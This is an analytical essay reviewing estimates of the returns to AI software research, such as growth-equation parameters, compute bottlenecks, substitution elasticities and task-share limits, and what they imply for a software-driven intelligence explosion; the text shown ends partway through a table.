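This value of r depends on the rate of software progress, which is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Tenfold progress would raise r in this example to 2.7, and the twofold to fiftyfold range would put it between 0.8 and 4.6.

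Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so researchers often have to estimate trends from a handful of models, which can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

Dividing growth rates also assumes that the field has been growing steadily for a long time, and computer chess shows how badly this assumption can mislead. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years. They converted its gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency, treating every 99 rating points as equivalent to a doubling of computing power. They measured research effort by the number of tests contributors ran each day to see whether proposed changes helped.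 Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4, but a model fitted to 255 readings gives 0.83.

The gap arises because a field can improve quickly while it still has easy gains left, even if research effort is not growing. Simple division attributes all of that improvement to growth in effort. If testing had stayed constant while Stockfish improved, simple division would have given an infinite r. The fitted model also uses the rises and falls in testing over time, so it can partly separate the effect of more research from progress that would have happened anyway.

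Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data are the best available. Its standard error of 0.15 still leaves a real chance that r is above 1. Contributors may also run more tests when the program seems easy to improve, which would make it harder to tell how much the testing itself caused the improvement. The measure of effort counts tests run on computers, so it is closer to a measure of experiments than of research labour. The difference matters because an automated workforce with a fixed stock of chips would have plenty of labour but could run only a limited number of experiments.

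### The published estimates

Other kinds of software have no comparable record, and researchers usually have only an average rate of improvement. For these fields, Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian statistics, which combine a starting assumption with data. They first assumed a 90% chance that r was between about 0.03 and 37, then narrowed that range using one average growth rate for each field. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill did the same for three fields of AI.

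Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated these returns for Forethought by comparing doubling times across software fields with the growth of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their range as 1 to 4. Forethought's simulation, which holds the stock of chips fixed, uses 0.4 to 3.6. Cunningham and colleagues get about 1 for language models by counting both staff and chips for experiments as research effort.

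| Field | Output measured | Input measured | Estimate of r | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | none given | Bloom and colleagues |
| Computer chess | Efficiency of Stockfish | Tests run per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | Solving efficiency | Authors in the field | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
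| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Solving efficiency | Authors in the field | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Training efficiency | Authors in the field | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed to learn a task | Authors in the field | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Training efficiency | Published research | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
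| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed to learn a task | Published research | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | Training efficiency | Published research | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Software fields | Doubling times of efficiency | Growth of research effort | no single figure | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | Training efficiency | Staff and chips for experiments | 1 | none given | Cunningham and colleagues |

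Software clearly seems to have higher returns than the economy as a whole, but it is much less clear that its returns are above 1. Among the estimates for AI, only Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models excludes 1, and it does so narrowly.

The rows above 1 are not independent evidence. Ho worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, Whitfill also worked on the one by Cunningham and colleagues, and nearly all of them rely on the same growth equation. If that equation is wrong for AI, so are all the estimates that rely on it. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, also has one of the weakest foundations. It combines a paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the old rule that hardware performance doubles every two years.

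### Counting the researchers

Most of the estimates measure a field's research labour by the number of people publishing in it. This could make the estimate of r too high or too low, depending on whether true effort grew faster or more slowly than that number.

Useful ideas often come from outside the field. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which pass information between layers and owe a lot to work on computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves out that contribution. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research effort has grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. If so, adding university effort to a company's own would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. If true effort doubled every 18 months instead of every 12, r would be 50% higher.

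New recruits may also be less productive than the people already in a field. If so, effective effort grows more slowly than headcount, and the estimate of r is again too low. Company staff counts include people who do no research. If a company hired sales staff faster than researchers, its total headcount would exaggerate the growth in research effort and the estimate of r would be too low, whereas if it hired researchers faster, the estimate would be too high.

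### Chips that grew alongside the researchers

AI researchers have had more chips almost every year, so an estimate of r that counts only people attributes to researchers some gains that depended on the chips. Chan and colleagues conclude that such an estimate is too high for a period when the stock of chips is fixed.

In the language-model example, including computing power as a research input lowers r from 1.3 to just under 1. Ho and Whitfill found that OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, faster than its staff, and estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. Both inputs were growing during that period. After full automation with fixed chips, only labour would grow, and this estimate does not show how far extra labour could make up for the experiments those chips could not run.

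Larger machines can also make new kinds of algorithm worth inventing. Researchers may pick the easiest improvements at each new scale and then move on to a larger one. OpenAI tried to avoid counting such gains in computer vision by measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI did not hold performance fixed in this way and estimated a doubling time of nine months. Replacing nine months with 16 would by itself lower an r of 1.4 to about 0.8.

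### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Some improvements save a larger share of computing power in large training runs than in small ones. The most detailed evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in November 2025 by Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues. They retrained older kinds of language model and compared them with newer ones at several sizes. According to Epoch AI's essay, they found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it largely replaced, in a run of 10^15 calculations. In a run 30 times as large, it was 26 times as efficient.

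Efficiency can therefore appear to improve even when nobody invents anything. A company that adopts the transformer and then trains ever larger models gets a bigger advantage over the old design each year. A researcher comparing models from different years would record that growing advantage as software progress. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6, or 9% a year.

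If this remainder were the only progress that could continue on a fixed stock of chips, r in the language-model example would fall to about 0.1. That estimate is too pessimistic, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips could still discover a new design that brings a large gain at today's scale, although the gain would not grow any further.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the problem:

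C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is AI capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and "min" selects the smaller of the two values in brackets. If T is 100, better algorithms raise capability until A also reaches 100 and C reaches 10,000. After that, even a million brilliant AI researchers could not raise capability further without more chips. In a less extreme version, better algorithms would still help beyond that point, but by less and less.

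Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is. Cunningham and colleagues think it shows conclusively that the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress is wrong. Ho is more cautious in the Epoch AI essay. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments that used at most about 10^18 calculations to runs 100,000 times as large, and they did not test the effect of better data. AI kept improving during the year before the essay although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs.

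Scale-dependent progress makes estimates of r too high for a world with fixed chips, though the size of this bias is less clear. Ho came to think a software-driven intelligence explosion was less likely, but still gave about a 15% chance to an extreme case in which software improves 100,000-fold in a year.

### Gains that the estimates leave out or count twice

Most measurements cover pre-training and largely miss post-training, when developers teach the model to reason, follow instructions or use tools. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models alone brought a gain equivalent to about ten times as much training compute. Leaving this out makes estimates of r too low, particularly when the measure of effort is a company's total staff, which includes the people who work on post-training even though the measure of output excludes their results. If efficiency really improves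 tenfold a year instead of threefold, the estimate of r roughly doubles.

Other errors in measuring efficiency make estimates of r too high. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT and needed only 3% as much computing power to train. But that 3% excludes the computing power used to train BERT, and DistilBERT could not exist without BERT. Leaving it out makes efficiency seem to improve more than thirtyfold, although nobody has learned to train a model of that quality from scratch with less computing power.

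Better data causes a similar problem. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, much of it from outside suppliers whose workers are not included in the companies' staff counts. If these workers' output has grown faster than the research staff, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution.

### Training efficiency and running efficiency

The feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a company can run, which depends on how much computing power each one needs while it works. But the estimates for computer vision and language models measure the computing power needed to train a model. Epoch AI warns that this mismatch makes the threshold of 1 less meaningful for these fields.

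Running efficiency may have improved faster than training efficiency. Figures that Tadepalli collects suggest that the compute needed to run a model that achieves a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance has fallen about 2.7-fold a year. If research effort grew equally fast for both, r would be about 18% higher for running efficiency. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, and the figure for running efficiency comes from a few models over a short period.

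Better training also makes AI more capable, so estimates based on training efficiency could be too low. The size of the correction depends on how many extra researchers a gain in capability is worth, which nobody knows.

Forethought's median r of 1.2, which it uses to simulate an intelligence explosion, depends on just such a conversion. Davidson starts from the estimate for computer vision and makes five adjustments:

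| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | × 2 | 2.8 |
| The estimate omits post-training | × about 1.4 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × about 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to design algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

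Each step has a sensible reason, but several are guesses, and changing almost any of them could move the result across the threshold. Davidson doubles r to allow for greater capability, a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would make the final figure about 1, and omitting the capability adjustment entirely would make it well below 1. Omitting the adjustment for larger machines would raise it well above 1.

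So the published estimates suggest that r could be above 1, but they don't justify confidence that it is. Sceptics are right that nobody has demonstrated increasing returns with a fixed stock of chips. But the evidence for diminishing returns is no better, since the chess estimate concerns a different kind of research and its interval also includes 1.

### Why the ratio is better supported than its parts

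Ho and Whitfill's estimates of lambda average 1.40, which conflicts with the usual assumption that lambda is below 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier economic studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

The high value probably reflects the method more than AI research. Steady growth reveals only the ratio of lambda to beta, so the separate estimates of each depend heavily on the starting assumptions, which allowed lambda to be far above 1. In the 2024 estimate for computer vision, the upper end of the 90% interval is about three times the lower end for r, but about 21 times for lambda (0.29 to 6.0).

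US productivity data have the same problem. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data are only about as useful for estimating lambda and beta separately as three independent years would be. In chess, the amount of testing rose and fell enough to separate them, giving a lambda of 0.39 and a beta of 0.48.

The difference matters for speed. If Chan and colleagues had kept r at 1.39 but used the lambda from chess, their tenfold speed-up would have taken more than four and a half years instead of 17 months. Predictions of a date or speed based on the published estimates therefore rely on the weakest part of those estimates.

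### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill expect further analysis of historical data to add little, so they propose experiments. One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on the same data, then repeat the test with old and new data. If most of the gain came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software-driven explosion less likely. That inference is strongest for data that people have to produce or collect, because if AI systems could make equally good data themselves, the improvement could still feed back into research.

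Another experiment would randomly assign research teams different computing budgets. If teams with small budgets found almost as many improvements as teams with large ones, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle, and the case for self-accelerating progress would be stronger. If the number of improvements fell nearly in proportion to the budget, a larger AI workforce would achieve little without more chips.

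Researchers could also check whether algorithms that work well in small training runs still work in large ones. Reliable small tests would let them try many ideas with little compute, but if promising methods often failed at larger sizes, every serious idea would need a large training run to test it. Only a few companies have enough chips to run this experiment at the scale of the leading models.

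Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the number of researchers as well as the computing power, and replacing some human teams with AI agents to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but they could help separate lambda from beta. For example, if managers expected doubling both to make progress 1.6 times as fast, lambda would be about 0.7.

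A company could then compare the benefit of extra researchers with the rising difficulty of the work. Suppose doubling the number of researchers with the same chips makes progress 1.3 times as fast. Progress would accelerate after full automation if each doubling of software quality took a team of fixed size 1.2 times as long as the one before, but would slow down if it took 1.5 times as long.

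## Whether computing power for experiments sets the pace

If the stock of chips is fixed, a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow even a huge automated workforce. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion.

Machine learning researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method is better, so they test it by training a model, which takes chips. More careful researchers would waste fewer experiments, but once they wasted none, another million researchers would only be waiting for the same chips. Progress would then slow down, because each improvement takes more experiments to find than the last. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so a company has to divide its chips between running those systems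 and running experiments.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

The strength of the objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, or sigma (σ), which measures how easily one research input can replace another. Economists often combine two inputs with this formula:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here F is research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

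Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, and that automation multiplies research labour by 100 while computing power stays the same:

- If σ is 0.5, F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) = 1.98.
- If σ is 1, F = √100 = 10.
- If σ is 2, F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 30.25.

| Sigma | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
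| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

When sigma is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the growth equation if computing power for experiments stays fixed:

- If sigma is above 1, software progress accelerates whenever lambda is larger than beta, as before.
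- If sigma is 1, only labour's share of research effort counts, so lambda × (1 − γ) must be larger than beta. At the two-thirds share for computing power that Ho and Whitfill estimated, this cuts r roughly threefold, to below 1.
- If sigma is below 1, beta must be negative, meaning that improvements become easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed staff of humans could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

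Most estimates of sigma from other industries are below 1. Epoch AI has cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which would limit AI progress to five or six times today's pace. Davidson collects a wider range of estimates, from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

Davidson doubts that these figures carry over to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become more intelligent or think faster. Studies over longer periods find higher values, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and AI researchers might reorganise in weeks. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing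 figures, but they do not show that sigma for AI research is 1 or more.

### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure sigma for AI research directly. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more chips per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to wages, and the size of the change reveals sigma:

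log(computing power ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of computing power)

If the price of chips halves and wages stay the same, a company with a sigma of 2 will use four times as much computing power per researcher, while a company with a sigma of 0.5 will use only about 1.4 times as much. When sigma is above 1, chips therefore take up a larger share of the budget as they get cheaper.

The data are patchy. Staff numbers come from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of computing power is the cost of renting the chips that each company probably used. The estimate of computing power used for research is the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent one-third as much on chips for research as for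 training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year.

These data give a sigma of 2.58, so researchers and chips would replace each other easily. Automated research could then accelerate without more chips, provided r was above 1.

### Experiments that grow with the largest models

That result treats a unit of computing power as equally useful in every year. But an experiment that taught researchers a lot about GPT-2 might teach them little about a model thousands of times as large. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

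E = x × research computing power ÷ training computing power

The factor x allows for learning from smaller experiments. If a run one-thousandth the size of the largest one is informative enough, x is 1,000. The estimate of sigma in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sigma of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

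An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and a company uses 380 times as much research computing power per employee. In the first version, the whole increase is a response to the lower price, so sigma is 2.58. But suppose the company's largest training run also grew 380-fold. Each experiment at that scale then costs 38 times as much, and the company runs as many per employee as before. It has not replaced any experiments with labour despite the higher price, so sigma is zero.

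Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | Sigma, computing power as the input | Sigma, large experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

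The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimates in the first column vary more than that suggests. Calculating chip prices differently lowers sigma from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards is above 1, but its margin of error easily includes 1.

The second column is more consistent, and there is a statistical reason to prefer it. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed sigma, which should not have happened if the first version were correct. But the second version depends more heavily on the assumed ratio of one-third. If research computing power is always a third of training computing power, the number of large experiments can change only through x, so the data contain no direct evidence of how companies respond when that number changes.

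More recent figures cast doubt on that ratio. Epoch AI finds that final training runs used less than half of the computing power for research and development at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 10% for OpenAI in 2024. The sources may define training differently. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would not affect sigma, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

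Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. The study is stronger evidence that the need for large experiments could decide the outcome than it is for any particular value of sigma.

### Why more efficient software may not be enough

One reply is that research depends on experiments rather than on chips themselves, and better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to train a given model, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of the same kind. Both inputs then grow in proportion to software quality, and so does research effort, whatever the value of sigma. Progress then accelerates whenever lambda is larger than beta, even if thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

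This reply fails if useful experiments have to keep up with the largest models. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten experiments, each using a tenth as much computing power as its largest training run. Software then becomes twice as efficient. The company could now run 20 experiments on models as capable as before, but it also uses the better software to train a more capable model on the same chips. An experiment a tenth the size of the new run needs as many chips as each old experiment did, so the company can still run only ten. In the formula for E, the efficiency gain multiplies the numerator and denominator equally and cancels out.

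A company could avoid this for a time by using each improvement to run the same AI researchers and experiments with less computing power, and waiting until later to make its largest models more capable. This could produce an enormous workforce of AI researchers, but they would be no more intelligent than before, and some of what they learned might not apply to the larger models.

Davidson offers a historical objection to the idea that large experiments are essential. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a sigma near zero with a fixed x, but weaker evidence that small experiments would be enough from now on, partly because some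 of the measured progress came from innovations that help only in large runs.

### Learning from small experiments

Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict how large models will behave from very small ones, and that more research could plausibly improve these predictions. A company that learned to rely on experiments a thousandth the size of its largest run, instead of a tenth, could run 100 times as many with the same computing power.

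A single gain of this kind would speed up research but would not remove the ceiling. To sustain an acceleration, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that were ever smaller relative to the largest models.

Sceptics answer that small experiments are least reliable for testing the most important improvements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), which describes research by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. A small experiment may therefore reject a method that would have worked at large scale, or approve one that stops helping when the model grows.

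Cunningham and colleagues suggest this pattern might partly reflect past incentives. Companies that expected more chips every year had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of small runs. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers might look for such algorithms and find them, as some academic laboratories already do. This could weaken the bottleneck, but nobody knows how many good ones exist.

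### Choosing better experiments

AI researchers could also get more from each chip by choosing experiments more wisely. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. In eight research tasks, the AI model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had one H100, a widely used AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt at each task by 24 human experts working under the same conditions.

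The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), where a score of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. This measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before. If that continued, better choices could make up for a large shortage of chips.

The models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts with no sign of acceleration. So the models have become much quicker at reaching good solutions but have improved less at finding outstanding ones. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Real research often requires working without a known scoring method. When they hid the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though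 with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The tasks also used only one chip, so they do not show whether the models can tell which results from small experiments will hold at scale.

The same study comes close to testing directly whether more thinking can replace computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for much longer between experiments. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. They also tested how well models could predict the results of experiments from their descriptions. A model that could predict results perfectly would not need to run the experiments. Today's best models have closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by about October 2030.

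For now, poor choices may limit AI agents' research more than a shortage of chips does. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents repeated eight research projects on much faster chips with matching budgets. Automated reviewers' average score for the work of one agent, Codex, fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. This shows only that the agents could not make good use of the faster chips. Once they design experiments well, a shortage of chips could start to matter, as it does for the best human researchers.

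### Progress without large experiments

AI researchers can make some improvements with few or no experiments, such as rewriting code to run faster, building better tools around an existing model, or generating training data. Davidson argues that the formula for research effort is misleading because it treats research as limited by whichever input is scarcest. If there are several routes to more capable AI, researchers can take the one that needs the fewest chips, so the objection holds only if a shortage of computing power blocks every route.

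Having several routes makes an early burst of progress more likely, but the gains from each could run out, and the gains from faster code and better tools probably would.

Davidson also tests the objection by imagining trillions of superintelligent researchers working with today's chips. Davidson finds it implausible that they would make progress less than ten times as fast, and somewhat implausible that they would make it less than 30 times as fast, and therefore puts sigma between about 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research about six times as fast if sigma is 0.83 and ten times as fast if it is 1. At 0.83, no amount of extra labour can make research more than 32 times as fast, so the shortage of chips would matter much more late in an explosion than at the start.

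This argument is only as good as the intuition behind it, which comes from reasoning about what such researchers could do and from conversations with people in the field. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply say the maximum speed is lower. He estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite the shortage of chips, software advances within a year would be equivalent to having 100,000 times as much training compute. That is an extreme outcome, so a smaller acceleration could be much more likely.

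### Data that would settle the question

In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including experiments, is not overwhelming. AI companies hold records that could make that evidence much stronger or weaker.

The most useful evidence would be a list of past experiments at AI companies, with the computing power each one used, the size of the company's largest training run at the time, and whether the company adopted the method. If the experiments behind successful methods stayed small while the largest runs grew, the more pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model would be wrong. If those experiments grew in proportion to the largest runs, more efficient software would do little to relieve the shortage of computing power. The list would also show how often a method that worked in a small experiment still worked in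 a large one.

Companies could also report how they divide their chips between experiments and AI researchers. As AI researchers need less computing power to run, a company should give them a growing share of its research chips if sigma is above 1, and a shrinking share if it is below 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. That figure is weak evidence about sigma so far, because AI coding started from a very small share and was becoming useful for many tasks for the first time. The share would be more informative once AI had taken over most of the work, because a further rise would then mean that OpenAI still gained more from extra thinking than from extra experiments.

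## Whether the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest

More chips would not help with work that only people can do. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work in a research project instant, but people must still do the other 10% in full. A project that used to take 100 days then takes ten, so research speeds up at most tenfold, however good AI becomes at its own share. The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

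Here h is the share of the work that only people can do, and s is how many times faster AI does the rest. If AI does its 90% ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days instead of 100, a speed-up of 5.3. If AI does it 100 times as fast, the speed-up is 9.2. Further improvement on the same tasks adds little, because the speed-up cannot exceed ten while people do 10% of the work. If AI takes over more tasks and the human share falls to 1%, that limit rises to 100.

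When tasks that improve slowly hold back overall growth, economists call it a Baumol effect. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries where productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower ones grows. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea to automation and conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of desktop computers. They have 100 million times as many transistors as were available to people in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive, partly because they still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

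Automation still helps despite this effect. If AI takes over a fixed set of research tasks and then stops, Aghion and colleagues find that technology ends up better than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the long-run growth rate is higher, because the same human researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. How fast the human share of tasks shrinks can therefore matter more than how large it is at any one time.

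### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The students could write more code and run more experiments, but this would not help much if none of them knew which experiments were worth running. Millions of copies of a mediocre AI system might have the same problem.

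Chan and colleagues point out that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, an AI system that reaches the genius's level adds more to research than existing estimates of r assume. This objection to counting copies therefore weakens the case for an early acceleration by large numbers of limited systems, but strengthens the case for a later one, once AI reaches that level.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that the equation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as efficiency, so in the equation many weaker attempts at a task can still replace one excellent attempt. Tadepalli considers this assumption more reasonable for one task than for research as a whole. The assumption is still hard to accept for a task such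 as choosing a research direction, where a thousand ordinary choices may be worth less than one very good one.

### Why neither kind of progress is enough alone

In Tadepalli's model, a company has a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips. Two limits apply to its research effort. It cannot exceed the total workforce, meaning the human staff plus the equivalent number of AI researchers that the chips can run. It also cannot exceed what the human staff could support if AI labour were unlimited:

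limit = human staff × (1 ÷ h)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Sigma (σ) is again the elasticity of substitution, here between research tasks. If sigma is 0, people must do their tasks in full, and a human share of 10% gives the tenfold limit from the opening example. The limit is higher if extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for less work on the human ones. It is 100-fold if sigma is 0.5, and about 370-fold if sigma is 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's main estimate.

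The table uses invented numbers to show how the limits interact. It gives research effort as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve without AI, with sigma set to 0.5.

| AI workforce compared with the human staff | 10% of tasks are human-only | 0.1% of tasks are human-only |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times as large | 55 | 100 |
| 9,900 times as large | 99 | 9,800 |

Making AI 100 times as efficient raises research effort from 55 to 99, just below the limit set by the tasks left to humans. Having AI do nearly all the tasks without making it more efficient raises research effort only to 100, because the same chips are spread over more tasks. Doing both raises it to about 9,800. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AIs doing research, while new capabilities alone do not.

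A software-driven intelligence explosion in this model therefore requires two conditions:

- efficiency returns = λ × η ÷ β, which must be above 1
- capability returns = λ × μ ÷ ((1 − σ) × β), which must also be above 1

Lambda and beta mean the same as in the growth equation. When software quality rises by 1%, efficiency rises by eta (η) percent and the human-only share falls by mu (μ) percent. The efficiency returns are r applied to the efficiency of running AI. The capability returns are the number of times the limit from human tasks doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

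The lower of the two numbers determines the long-run outcome. If the efficiency returns are 3 and the capability returns are 0.8, progress eventually slows, because the tasks only people can do hold up a growing AI workforce. If the numbers are the other way round, progress also slows, because AI can do almost everything but there is too little of it. The human-only share never reaches zero in this model, so an explosion is possible without full automation, but only if the share keeps shrinking fast enough.

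### From time horizons to the human share

For the efficiency condition, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of AI performance falls. The estimate for running a model gets half the weight, and three estimates for training share the rest equally. The weighted average corresponds to a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency a year. Staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Dividing the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth by the logarithm of yearly staff growth gives 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

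Capability is harder to measure, because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli estimates how quickly the human-only share shrinks from METR's time horizons, using four assumptions:

1. The difficulty of a task is the time that a human expert needs for it.
2. An AI system can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it.
3. Tasks count in proportion to the time they take, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.
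4. Above a certain length, the amount of work in longer tasks falls off in a regular pattern called a Pareto tail. Each doubling of the time horizon then removes the same fraction of the remaining human work.

METR's benchmark includes 96 tasks whose lengths come from timed human attempts. Tadepalli uses these tasks to estimate that each doubling of the 50% time horizon removes about 60% of the remaining work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute, which would not grow in a software-driven explosion.

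Together, these figures imply that software progress alone cuts the human-only share by about 69% a year. With a sigma of 0.61, a cut of about 28% a year would be enough to meet the capability condition. The ratio of the underlying growth rates gives capability returns of 3.45.

### Both conditions hold in about half of the simulations

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew each of them at random from a range and repeated this 200,000 times.

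| | Main estimate | Median of the draws | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
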